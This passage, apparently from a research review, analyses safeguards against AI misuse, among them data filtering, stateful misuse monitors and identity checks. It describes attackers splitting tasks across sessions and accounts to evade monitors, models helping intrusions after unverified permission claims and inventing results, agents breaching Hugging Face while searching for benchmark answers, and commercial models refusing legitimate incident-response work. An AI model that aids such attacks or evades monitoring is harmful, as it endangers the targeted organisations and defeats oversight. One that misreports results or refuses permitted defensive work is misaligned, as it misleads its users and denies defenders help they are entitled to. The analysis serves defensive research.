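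Their own experiments used protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

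In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make filtering more thorough by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing, while filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30. These factors measure how little the models learned initially, not how hard it is to teach them later. Against deliberate fine-tuning, Rathi and Radford report a tenfold advantage over a leading unlearning method.

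In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to data filtering. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
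|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

Larger models needed more text to recover with suppression, but not with filtering alone. The increase held at every size tested, which is encouraging if the trend continues in much larger models. The barrier is still low, because the largest model needed only 2.09 million tokens to recover, roughly 0.01 percent of the about 20 billion in its original training.

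Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the evidence for durability in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the measured advantage of filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear or even reverse when they represented the same models differently. Slow recovery under one set-up therefore doesn't guarantee slow recovery under another. However, they ran each test three times, for only 293 updates, so the result doesn't establish what would happen over 10,000 steps.

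Filtering training data also requires developers to know what to remove. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but note that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. They recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards.

An attacker's biggest remaining obstacle may be data rather than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research dataset for their attacks, and its creators had spent more than $200,000 on the dataset and related tests. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. However, the January 2026 study suggests that harmless answers from a strong model can partly replace harmful training data. The attacks on filtered models mostly used material about the removed subject, so they don't show how well filtering would withstand training on a strong model's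 harmless answers.

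## Agents that run ordinary security tools in cyber operations

An attacker can also connect an unmodified model to ordinary software. For cyber operations, much of this is software that security testers already use to look for weaknesses in a client's network, such as scanners and password testers. Many of these programs are free. An agent can run them, read the results and choose what to try next.

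Refusal tests use plainly harmful requests, so they are poorly suited to this arrangement, in which an agent hands out small technical jobs such as checking whether a login works or summarising a database. Security testers routinely do the same jobs with the owner's permission, and nothing in the request proves whether that permission exists. The scanners have no mechanism for refusing, and ordinary code can keep track of the plan so that no model has to see all of it. As in the experiments on divided coding tasks, a model could refuse every request in a test and still carry out much of a real break-in.

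### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and over the next ten days it closed the accounts it had identified and notified affected organisations.

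The group built a framework that gave small jobs to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate when judged alone, and the framework kept track of the whole operation. Most of the tools were open-source programs for security testing. The group mainly wrote code to connect these programs to Claude, not to create new ways to break in.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At peak times, the system made several requests per second, faster than anyone could type them.

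Claude also invented results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. For the same reason, an evaluator who accepted an agent's own account would overstate the attack success rate.

The 80 to 90 percent figure describes how Claude and its operators divided the tactical work and excludes the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work, as CyberScoop reported in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI.

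Klein's estimate is closer to a measure of misuse uplift, but it measures labour saved rather than additional break-ins. If ten skilled people could have broken into the same organisations without Claude, then Claude would not have raised the success rate, even though it would have greatly reduced the labour needed. Anthropic doesn't say how many intrusions the group could have achieved without Claude.

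### What outside experts doubted

Other researchers had little evidence to check the account against. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to look for the same attackers in their own networks. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared them privately with partners. Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The campaign's heavy reliance on ordinary tools makes it less novel as hacking, but fits the concern about refusal tests.

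Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools, a baseline that was missing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but found it alarming that an AI had largely coordinated them.

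The researcher Daniel Card, quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, went further and called the announcement a marketing stunt. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to notice them, and wondered whether they wanted publicity.

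Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing both to build powerful models and to catch people who misuse them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, draws on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. The general method is plausible, and several of the sceptics accept it. The figure for Claude's share of the work is Anthropic's own estimate, based on logs that outsiders haven't seen.

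### What attackers' own logs show

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study of material that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. The material includes records of prompts, standing instructions for agents, and the programs and data that the attackers produced. The attackers had exposed it online by mistake, Talos's Nick Biasini said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The logs come from several companies' products, whereas Anthropic could see only how the espionage group used Claude.

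Talos found that attackers usually overcame refusals by simple means, often just an unverified claim of permission. This helps explain Tentler's puzzle, because the attackers didn't need a secret method.

The attackers' results depended heavily on skill. One French-speaking attacker, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to build software for exploiting a publicly known flaw. Parts of the software didn't work as described. The attacker had a list of 9,180 internet-connected systems, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them, or 0.6 percent. Even a low success rate can mean serious harm when automation makes each attempt easy.

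Other attempts failed outright. An agent working for a Brazilian operator tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. In a bulk email operation, an AI spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused. More skilled operators did better. One group divided its campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective, and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

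One Spanish-speaking attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in an app. The model refused, and the attacker switched to an unrestricted model, which did the work quickly. In at least one later case, the attacker's agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The first model behaved as its developer intended and would have passed a refusal test, but its refusal seems to have delayed the attacker without preventing the harm.

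The timing of a refusal matters too. Another model repeatedly objected to helping someone build a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic tool. An evaluator who counted refusals over the whole conversation would record many, even though the attacker already had something useful.

We can't estimate from these cases how often safeguards fail. The sample contains only people careless enough to expose their logs, so it probably underrepresents the most careful attackers. People who gave up after a refusal may also have left little evidence. Talos doesn't give the total number of attackers or the share of requests that models refused. Some people in the logs may have been legitimate testers, since Talos often couldn't tell whether those who claimed to have permission really did.

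### How much skill attackers still need

Anthropic's data seem at first to contradict Talos on skill. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100, combining the threat its user posed, the model's ability to enable the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. Squaring this suggests that skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation.

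The two findings are compatible because Talos looked at how well the attackers' projects worked, while Anthropic's score also reflects harm that might have happened. A novice can get a lot of dangerous help and still fail to use it. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would tend to weaken the correlation.

Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 of the attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high risk to its scaffolding, the software around the model that let it carry out many steps in a row. This evidence comes from a single group and their own scoring method, but an evaluator who only counted the techniques a model had helped with would have placed the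 most dangerous group in the data among many medium-risk ones.

Scaffolding took expertise to build in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), anyone can now download agent frameworks that reproduce much of what the espionage group built. The company found the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

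In one case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations. In another, a single politically motivated attacker took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often inexperienced attackers succeed. One of the undergraduates had also interned at a security company, so the two weren't complete novices.

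Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may be the reason, but the models were also available for only part of the period from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, or attackers may not have needed the newer models. All the cyber cases in the report involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were evidently capable enough to help with serious intrusions.

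### Whether the capability lies in the model or the system around it

Restricting access to one model may achieve little if much of the danger comes from the surrounding software. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners so that they could repair critical software. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

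Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, replied that "the moat is the system, not the model". AISLE has an interest in this conclusion because it runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, using models from several developers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested cheaper models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

Fort first tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. Fort gave each model the flawed function (a short, self-contained piece of code), explained where its data came from, and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw, including a small open-weight model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only one of the eight recovered the full explanation, and the prompts often included hints.

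A model could do well on one flaw and badly on the other. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but wrongly rated the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort concludes that no single model is best at all security work, and that the system must direct each model and check its answers.

Critics in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by selecting the relevant code. The chance of finding a flaw in a large program is roughly

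*P*(selecting the right code) × *P*(recognising the flaw in that code).

Fort measured only whether a model recognises a flaw when given the right function. A model that always does so may still find nothing if it never looks at that function. Fort acknowledges this and suggests using cheap models to examine everything instead of choosing carefully where to look.

False alarms matter when models examine every function in a program. After an outside critic, Chase Brower, reported that one of the small models still flagged the repaired FreeBSD code as flawed, Fort gave both versions to six models, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. If the same false-alarm rate held for a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a scan would raise about 667 alarms, only one of them real.

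The actual number would probably be lower, because most functions resemble the flawed code less than its repaired version does. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, raised no false alarms in three runs. But three runs are too few to show that it is reliable, since a model that was wrong half the time would still pass all three one time in eight.

Fort responds that a good system filters out false alarms before a person sees them. AISLE reports using a range of models to find more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects, which suggests that such a system can work. But Fort tested the small models without the system, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AISLE's record they could reproduce, or how much better the system would do with Mythos.

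The critics also pointed out that none of the cheaper models had built a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic says that Mythos did this by itself for the FreeBSD flaw. Fort only asked the cheaper models to describe an exploit in words, and gave them no tools to build or test one. Some of their ideas looked plausible to Fort, but nobody tried them, so the tests don't show whether those models could have succeeded with tools. This gap matters less to a defender who wants to repair a flaw than to an attacker who needs a working exploit.

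Fort's evidence supports only the conclusion that keeping Mythos from attackers doesn't stop them from recognising a simple flaw once a person or program has led them to the right code. The critics say the restriction could still make it harder to search large programs or build exploits, but they don't measure that benefit either. Measuring it would require running Mythos and the cheaper models inside the same system, on whole programs, and comparing the number of working exploits.

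Any benefit may also be short-lived, because other developers are building capable models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The models found previously unknown flaws and combined them to reach Hugging Face's production database without access to its source code. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters for the test, so ordinary customers couldn't have used them in the same way. Still, within about three months of the Mythos announcement, another company's models could carry out an entire intrusion.

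Restrictions also affect defenders. In June 2026, the Trump administration moved to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter warning that the restrictions would weaken cyber defences and asking the administration to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their warning was expert opinion, not a measured loss, but the Hugging Face breach soon provided an example of what defenders can lose when a model won't help them.

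### When refusals hinder the response to an attack

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's models were trying to solve a cybersecurity benchmark and searched Hugging Face's data for the answers. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but they kept replacing failed attempts with new ones. An agent that works this way would respond to an occasional refusal as it does to any other failure, by trying something else.

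When Hugging Face's staff began investigating the attack, they didn't yet know who was responsible. They wanted to use AI models to reconstruct it from the logs, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. Commercial models blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own infrastructure, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the logs, which referred to stolen credentials, on the company's systems.

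Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work. The public safeguards hindered only the defenders in this incident, because OpenAI had weakened the corresponding safeguards on the models that attacked. This is unusual, since most attackers can't switch off a company's filters. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and benefits when people see their value, but it said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

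A refusal test made up only of harmful requests wouldn't reveal that a model also refuses legitimate security work. Out of context, a request to analyse malicious commands can look like it came from an attacker, and refusing it might even raise the model's score. In the Talos logs, models made the opposite error and helped people who falsely claimed to have permission. Both errors fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the information a model lacks.

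Companies can supply some of the missing information by checking who their users are. By October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered approved security staff fewer restrictions for work such as responding to attacks and analysing malware. The company aims to review applications for this level of access within two days. Defenders need approval in advance because two days is a long time in a breach that lasts four or five days. Anthropic warns that even with approval, its safeguards may block some permitted work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a similar programme after the breach.

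Verified access would also be valuable to a thief. In its September report, Anthropic described attackers who stole the digital keys that customers' software uses to reach its models, then ran their own operations under the customers' names and at the customers' expense. Members of the verification programme must replace such keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 members at the basic level can no longer use long-lived keys.

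In an August 2026 newsletter, Cisco Talos argued that organisations should set the limits on their own defensive AI and be able to lift particular safeguards during an authorised investigation. Hugging Face likewise advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. Defenders then don't have to wait for a provider's approval, but they need suitable hardware and staff who know how to use it. Open-weight models give defenders an alternative to commercial models but no exclusive advantage, because attackers can download them too.

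## Detecting a task spread over many requests and accounts

A stateful monitor is a safeguard that judges each request together with earlier ones. A company might want one to detect fraudulent job applications. Someone seeking a remote job under a false identity can ask a language model for a cover letter and later for help with interview questions, and each request looks like any other applicant's. Brown and colleagues, who built the test of hard biology questions described earlier, cite a real scheme of this kind and argue that a provider can recognise it only by looking across many requests. The espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 also took advantage of safeguards that judge requests alone, by spreading small jobs over separate sessions.

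### How a stateful monitor works

The simplest way to group requests is by account. In the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, a classifier scores each request for harmfulness, and the monitor keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests from each user's history. A monitor that kept only the latest requests would lose an early suspicious request once the user had sent enough ordinary ones. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests, most suspicious first, and labels the user harmful or harmless. The service then denies later requests from users labeled harmful.

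Showing a monitor more history doesn't necessarily help it detect a spread-out task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that merely saw more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

Other monitors work across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that turns each request and its conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It adds the request to the group of earlier requests with the most similar meaning, or starts a new group if none is close enough. It stores each group's suspicious requests and drops duplicates.

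A second, slower check runs if the new request looks suspicious by itself or if its group contains several moderately suspicious requests. A language model then reads the related requests from different accounts and decides whether to allow the new one. Most requests skip this check, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

Grouping requests by meaning is hard because the parts of one project can concern different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robot builder who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to find earlier requests that serve the same purpose as a new one, and it did this better than much larger models built to find similar text. A filter then judges the new request together with the earlier ones the model found.

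### Detection rates in favourable conditions

Brown and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Adding a user's history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the monitor was the language model Llama-3-70B. For Llama Guard, a smaller model they trained on examples of the attack, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

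A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms. When one request in 100 was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90 percent of the harmful cases, only 13 percent of the monitor's flags were correct. For a classifier that judged each request alone, the figure was 1.5 percent. Using history made a flag nearly nine times as likely to be correct, but a company that closed accounts based on these flags would still be wrong about seven times in eight.

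The results also depend on the company being able to trace all of a user's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, but say this takes money and effort and may look unusual. They also note that closing accounts helped disrupt the 2025 espionage campaign, although Anthropic did not say how the group had divided its activity among the accounts.

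Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested a new monitor on simulated traffic in which they hid attacks spread over many accounts. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of the attacks and refused 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75 percent and refused 2.7 percent. At 100 to one, the new monitor caught 66 percent and the standard one 55 percent, and each refused about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations.

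In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, that 1.5 percent comes to about 400 wrongful refusals. The researchers also counted an attack as caught once the monitor denied any one harmful request, even if the attacker had already made progress by then. They conclude that stateful monitoring helps but does not solve the problem.

They also had six people attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. This exposed weaknesses in the grouping, which they then improved. The test also showed, unexpectedly, that a monitor designed for divided tasks helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts.

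*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no reliable account information. Its monitor uses two models to compare the meanings of requests. One learns to group the scattered parts of a harmful aim, and the other keeps harmless requests from looking suspicious merely because they share a subject. In the paper's tests, the monitor detected more than 76 percent of harmful aims and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests.

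These results depend on what the harmless users ask for. In the clustering test, they mostly did ordinary coding and web tasks. Detection is much harder when harmless users request exactly the same pieces as the attacker.

### Why identical logs can hide different outcomes

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examines that harder case and distinguishes the requests that a service can link from the answers that one party can pool. A service can link requests if, for instance, they come from the same account or show a telling timing pattern. A party can pool answers if it receives them all and can combine them, whichever accounts they came through. An attacker with five unconnected accounts has five separate groups of requests but a single pool of answers. A family that shares one account may look like a single user even if its members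 never combine what they learn.

Suppose a service will tell an account either half of a cupboard's four-digit code, but never both. One account asks for the first half, and another asks for the second. A thief might control both accounts, join the halves and open the cupboard. Or the accounts might belong to two employees who each look after one half and never share it. The service's logs are identical in both cases, because the requests, accounts and times are the same.

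A monitor that relies on the log must behave the same way in both worlds. If it allows both requests, the thief gets in. If it refuses one, it stops the thief in the first world but wrongly refuses an employee in the second. Closer analysis of the log doesn't help, because Sun and colleagues prove that risk scores, summaries, draft answers and anything else the service computes from the log are just as likely in one world as in the other. The monitor can tell the worlds apart only by using information from outside the log.

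The argument shows only that two logs can be identical. In practice, attackers may leave patterns. If harmless users keep returning through accounts that the service recognises, while the attacker's requests come from new accounts, the monitor can treat new accounts as more suspicious. Sun and colleagues calculated how well an ideal monitor could perform if it knew exactly what each request provided. If only the attacker used new accounts, it could stop every attacker who tried only once by refusing about 0.8 percent of comparable harmless requests. If harmless users also arrived through new accounts, it would have to refuse 17.5 percent.

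### A test with matched harmless requests

Sun and colleagues then tested practical monitors on 91 synthetic programming tasks with unauthorised cyber purposes, run only in an isolated environment. Two commercial models refused the tasks when asked for them whole, and the attacker's own open-weight model couldn't complete them, but a strong model would supply the parts one by one. The tasks required 365 parts. Programs tested both the parts and the finished products, so the results don't depend on an AI judging success.

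The researchers also assembled 11,393 requests that each ask for the same function as one of the attacker's requests, but in a harmless context and without anyone combining the answer with the rest of the task. They repeatedly changed which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor couldn't succeed by learning the attacker's style. Another 1.5 million requests represented ordinary, unrelated use.

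A monitor could refuse at most 1 percent of matched harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. The overall rate of wrongful refusal is

(*π* × *M*) + ((1 − *π*) × *U*),

where *π* is the share of harmless requests that match a protected task, *M* is the refusal rate for those requests, and *U* is the rate for unrelated ones. If 10 percent of harmless requests match, the two limits together allow

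(0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 0.5%) = 0.55%.

For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 5,500 wrongful refusals, 1,000 of them to people with matched requests.

A low overall rate of wrongful refusal can hide frequent refusals for a small group. In one part of the study, matched requests made up 0.061 percent of harmless traffic. One monitor refused 16 percent of them, but its overall rate of wrongful refusal was 0.015 percent. A company that looked only at the overall figure would think the monitor almost harmless, while many of the security staff and programmers who needed those functions might find it unusable.

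How much protection do these limits leave room for? Suppose that nothing about an account gives the attacker away. To protect a task, the monitor has to withhold one necessary part, which means refusing everyone who asks for it. It does least damage by choosing the part that the fewest harmless users want. If *D* is the total number of harmless requests for those parts across all the tasks, and *B* is the number of harmless requests that the monitor may refuse on average, the lowest possible attack success rate is

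max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

In this dataset, *D* is 1,998. A monitor limited to refusing 1 percent of the 11,393 requests can refuse about 114, so even an ideal monitor couldn't reduce the success rate below about 94 percent.

The study compared ten policies: no monitor, eight practical monitors, and one policy with privileged information about what each request provides. These are some of the results for attackers who made one attempt at each part:

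| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted version of TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AI judge with a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| AI judge with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

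None of the ten gave useful protection within the limits. The best practical monitor within both limits stopped only 2.4 percent of attacks. The policy with exact knowledge stopped them all, but only by refusing more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. On 11 families of tasks that were new to the monitors, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded under every policy within the limits.

Most of the monitors could identify what a request was for. Five of the eight scoring methods separated protected functions from unrelated requests with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. The monitors failed because they couldn't determine where the answer would go. For comparison, Sun and colleagues included a hypothetical monitor with full information about who will pool which answers. It stops every attack without refusing any harmless requests.

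The zeros for TwinGate and the clustering monitor come from adapted versions and don't mean that the original systems are useless. The clustering monitor's good results came at refusal rates of 1.5 percent or more, which these limits rule out, and its adapted version used a small AI judge. The adapted TwinGate initially read less than 5 percent of each request because of a length limit. When the researchers fixed this, it became better at recognising protected functions but still blocked nothing within the refusal limits.

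Repeated attempts remove most of the remaining protection. An attacker learns from each refusal which approach failed, while the service still doesn't know whether it stopped an attacker or an innocent user. In a comparison designed to favour the defence, first attempts succeeded about 9 percent of the time against one monitor and 0 percent against another. Allowing a second attempt raised both rates to almost 99 percent.

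The study doesn't show how often such attacks succeed on real services. Its tasks are synthetic, AI models wrote the matched requests, and no public data show how many real users ask for the same things as attackers or how often attackers pool answers across accounts. The results also depend heavily on how many harmless requests match each of the attacker's. When each had only one harmless counterpart, one monitor cut the success of first attempts to 40 percent within the limits, although success rose to 84 percent by the fifth attempt. Monitoring may therefore work better for specialised knowledge that few people legitimately need than for common programming functions.

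### Verified identity and the cost of new accounts

A service that knows which accounts belong to the same person can combine the accounts' histories. Anthropic introduced identity checks for Claude in April 2026, in what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Users who are checked submit a government photo ID and a selfie.

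Identity checks reduce users' privacy, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic's *Identity verification* explains that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and may use them only for verification and preventing fraud. The checks can also shut people out, because Anthropic rejects digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper IDs, which may be all that someone waiting for a replacement passport has.

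Linking more requests can also cause false alarms. A consultant who works for several clients may ask about unrelated systems, and those requests can look like parts of one attack when a monitor combines them. Even with identity verification, two account holders could work together by sharing answers, or one person could use someone else's identity.

Cryptography could reduce the loss of privacy. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes credentials that let people prove a fact, such as having passed an identity check, without revealing the personal data behind it. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes identifiers that outsiders can't link together but an administrator can still revoke. People could use a new identifier for each interaction or keep a fixed one for a party they trust.

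Giving customers a new identifier for each request would protect privacy best, but it would hide the links between requests that a stateful monitor needs. One fixed identifier per customer for each service seems a better compromise. The company could then connect a customer's requests without learning the customer's name, provided that the credential issuer prevented people from collecting several credentials.

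A cheaper measure is to require a fee, a deposit or a waiting period for each new account. The requirement would have to be substantial to deter a serious attacker. In one part of the study by Sun and colleagues, attackers who used a new identity for every request needed an average of between three and six identities per task. A fee of $20 per account would add only about $70 to $110 per task, which is trivial for a state-backed group but an obstacle for a student in a poor country.

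Requiring payment also reduces privacy, because payments leave records that identify people. A waiting period delays every honest newcomer, and a monitor that is stricter with new accounts will wrongly refuse newcomers most often. Attackers can avoid the payment and the wait by stealing established accounts, as some of those in Anthropic's September report did with customers' digital keys.

### Permission for sensitive work

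Companies can also ask people for evidence that they have a legitimate reason to do sensitive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three levels of access, and OpenAI runs a similar programme. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

If most people with a legitimate need for a sensitive function obtained permission to use it, few harmless requests that resemble an attacker's would remain in ordinary traffic. A monitor could then be stricter with that traffic without refusing as many innocent people.

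That strictness would burden the users who remained. Anthropic doesn't offer its programme on the free plan, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that approval isn't automatic. A hobbyist or student may have the same honest purpose as a professional but no organisation to vouch for it. Applicants to OpenAI may also have to describe their organisation and their planned work, which can be confidential.

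Individuals in OpenAI's programme go through a government ID check, and since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members without one return to standard access. The passkey makes approved accounts harder to steal, but it adds another requirement for honest users. Approved users can still misuse their access, so the provider still has to monitor them.

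### Sharing between providers and the steps nobody sees

An attacker who sends each part of a task to a different company leaves only a fragment in each company's log. Companies could put the fragments together by exchanging information. Technical traces like those Anthropic shared from the 2025 campaign help people find an attack that has already happened, but to stop one in progress, companies would have to compare requests almost immediately.

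Sun and colleagues don't list sharing between companies as a possible remedy, and their results suggest that merging logs would not be enough. The policy with exact knowledge refused 22 percent of matched harmless requests because it assumed that one person might pool the answers to everyone's requests. A merged log would contain more requests from unrelated people that happened to fit together. Sharing would therefore need reliable links between a person's accounts at different companies, which would make it much more intrusive.

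Full requests can contain medical details, unpublished research or a client's source code. Companies could share less, for example only the identifiers of accounts they had closed for misuse. This would protect the content of conversations but would not help them detect an attack that none of them had recognised. It would also spread mistakes, since someone wrongly banned by one company could lose access to all the leading models and might not know which company to ask for a correction.

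Even a complete record from every provider would leave out whatever attackers do on their own computers. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a private open-weight model divided each task and put the answers together, so neither the plan nor the finished product reached the service. A more capable private model could also produce some of the parts itself. If a task had four parts and the attacker's model could handle three, the providers' combined logs would contain one ordinary-looking request and no related requests to group it with.

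## Why results for separate safeguards cannot be multiplied

No refusal, filter or monitor catches everything, so developers combine several, hoping each catches what the others miss. Security engineers call this defence in depth. A company might use refusal training with one filter for requests and another for answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such combinations as increasingly common, but notes that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

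Layered safeguards look very strong if their failure rates can be multiplied. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in 10 billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate stays at 10 percent. Testing each technique separately gives the same ten results in both cases. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recommends layers on the grounds that the mistakes of different safeguards are "likely to be uncorrelated", but researchers had hardly tested this assumption at the time.

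### How correlation changes the result

Suppose two layers check the same input, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same inputs.

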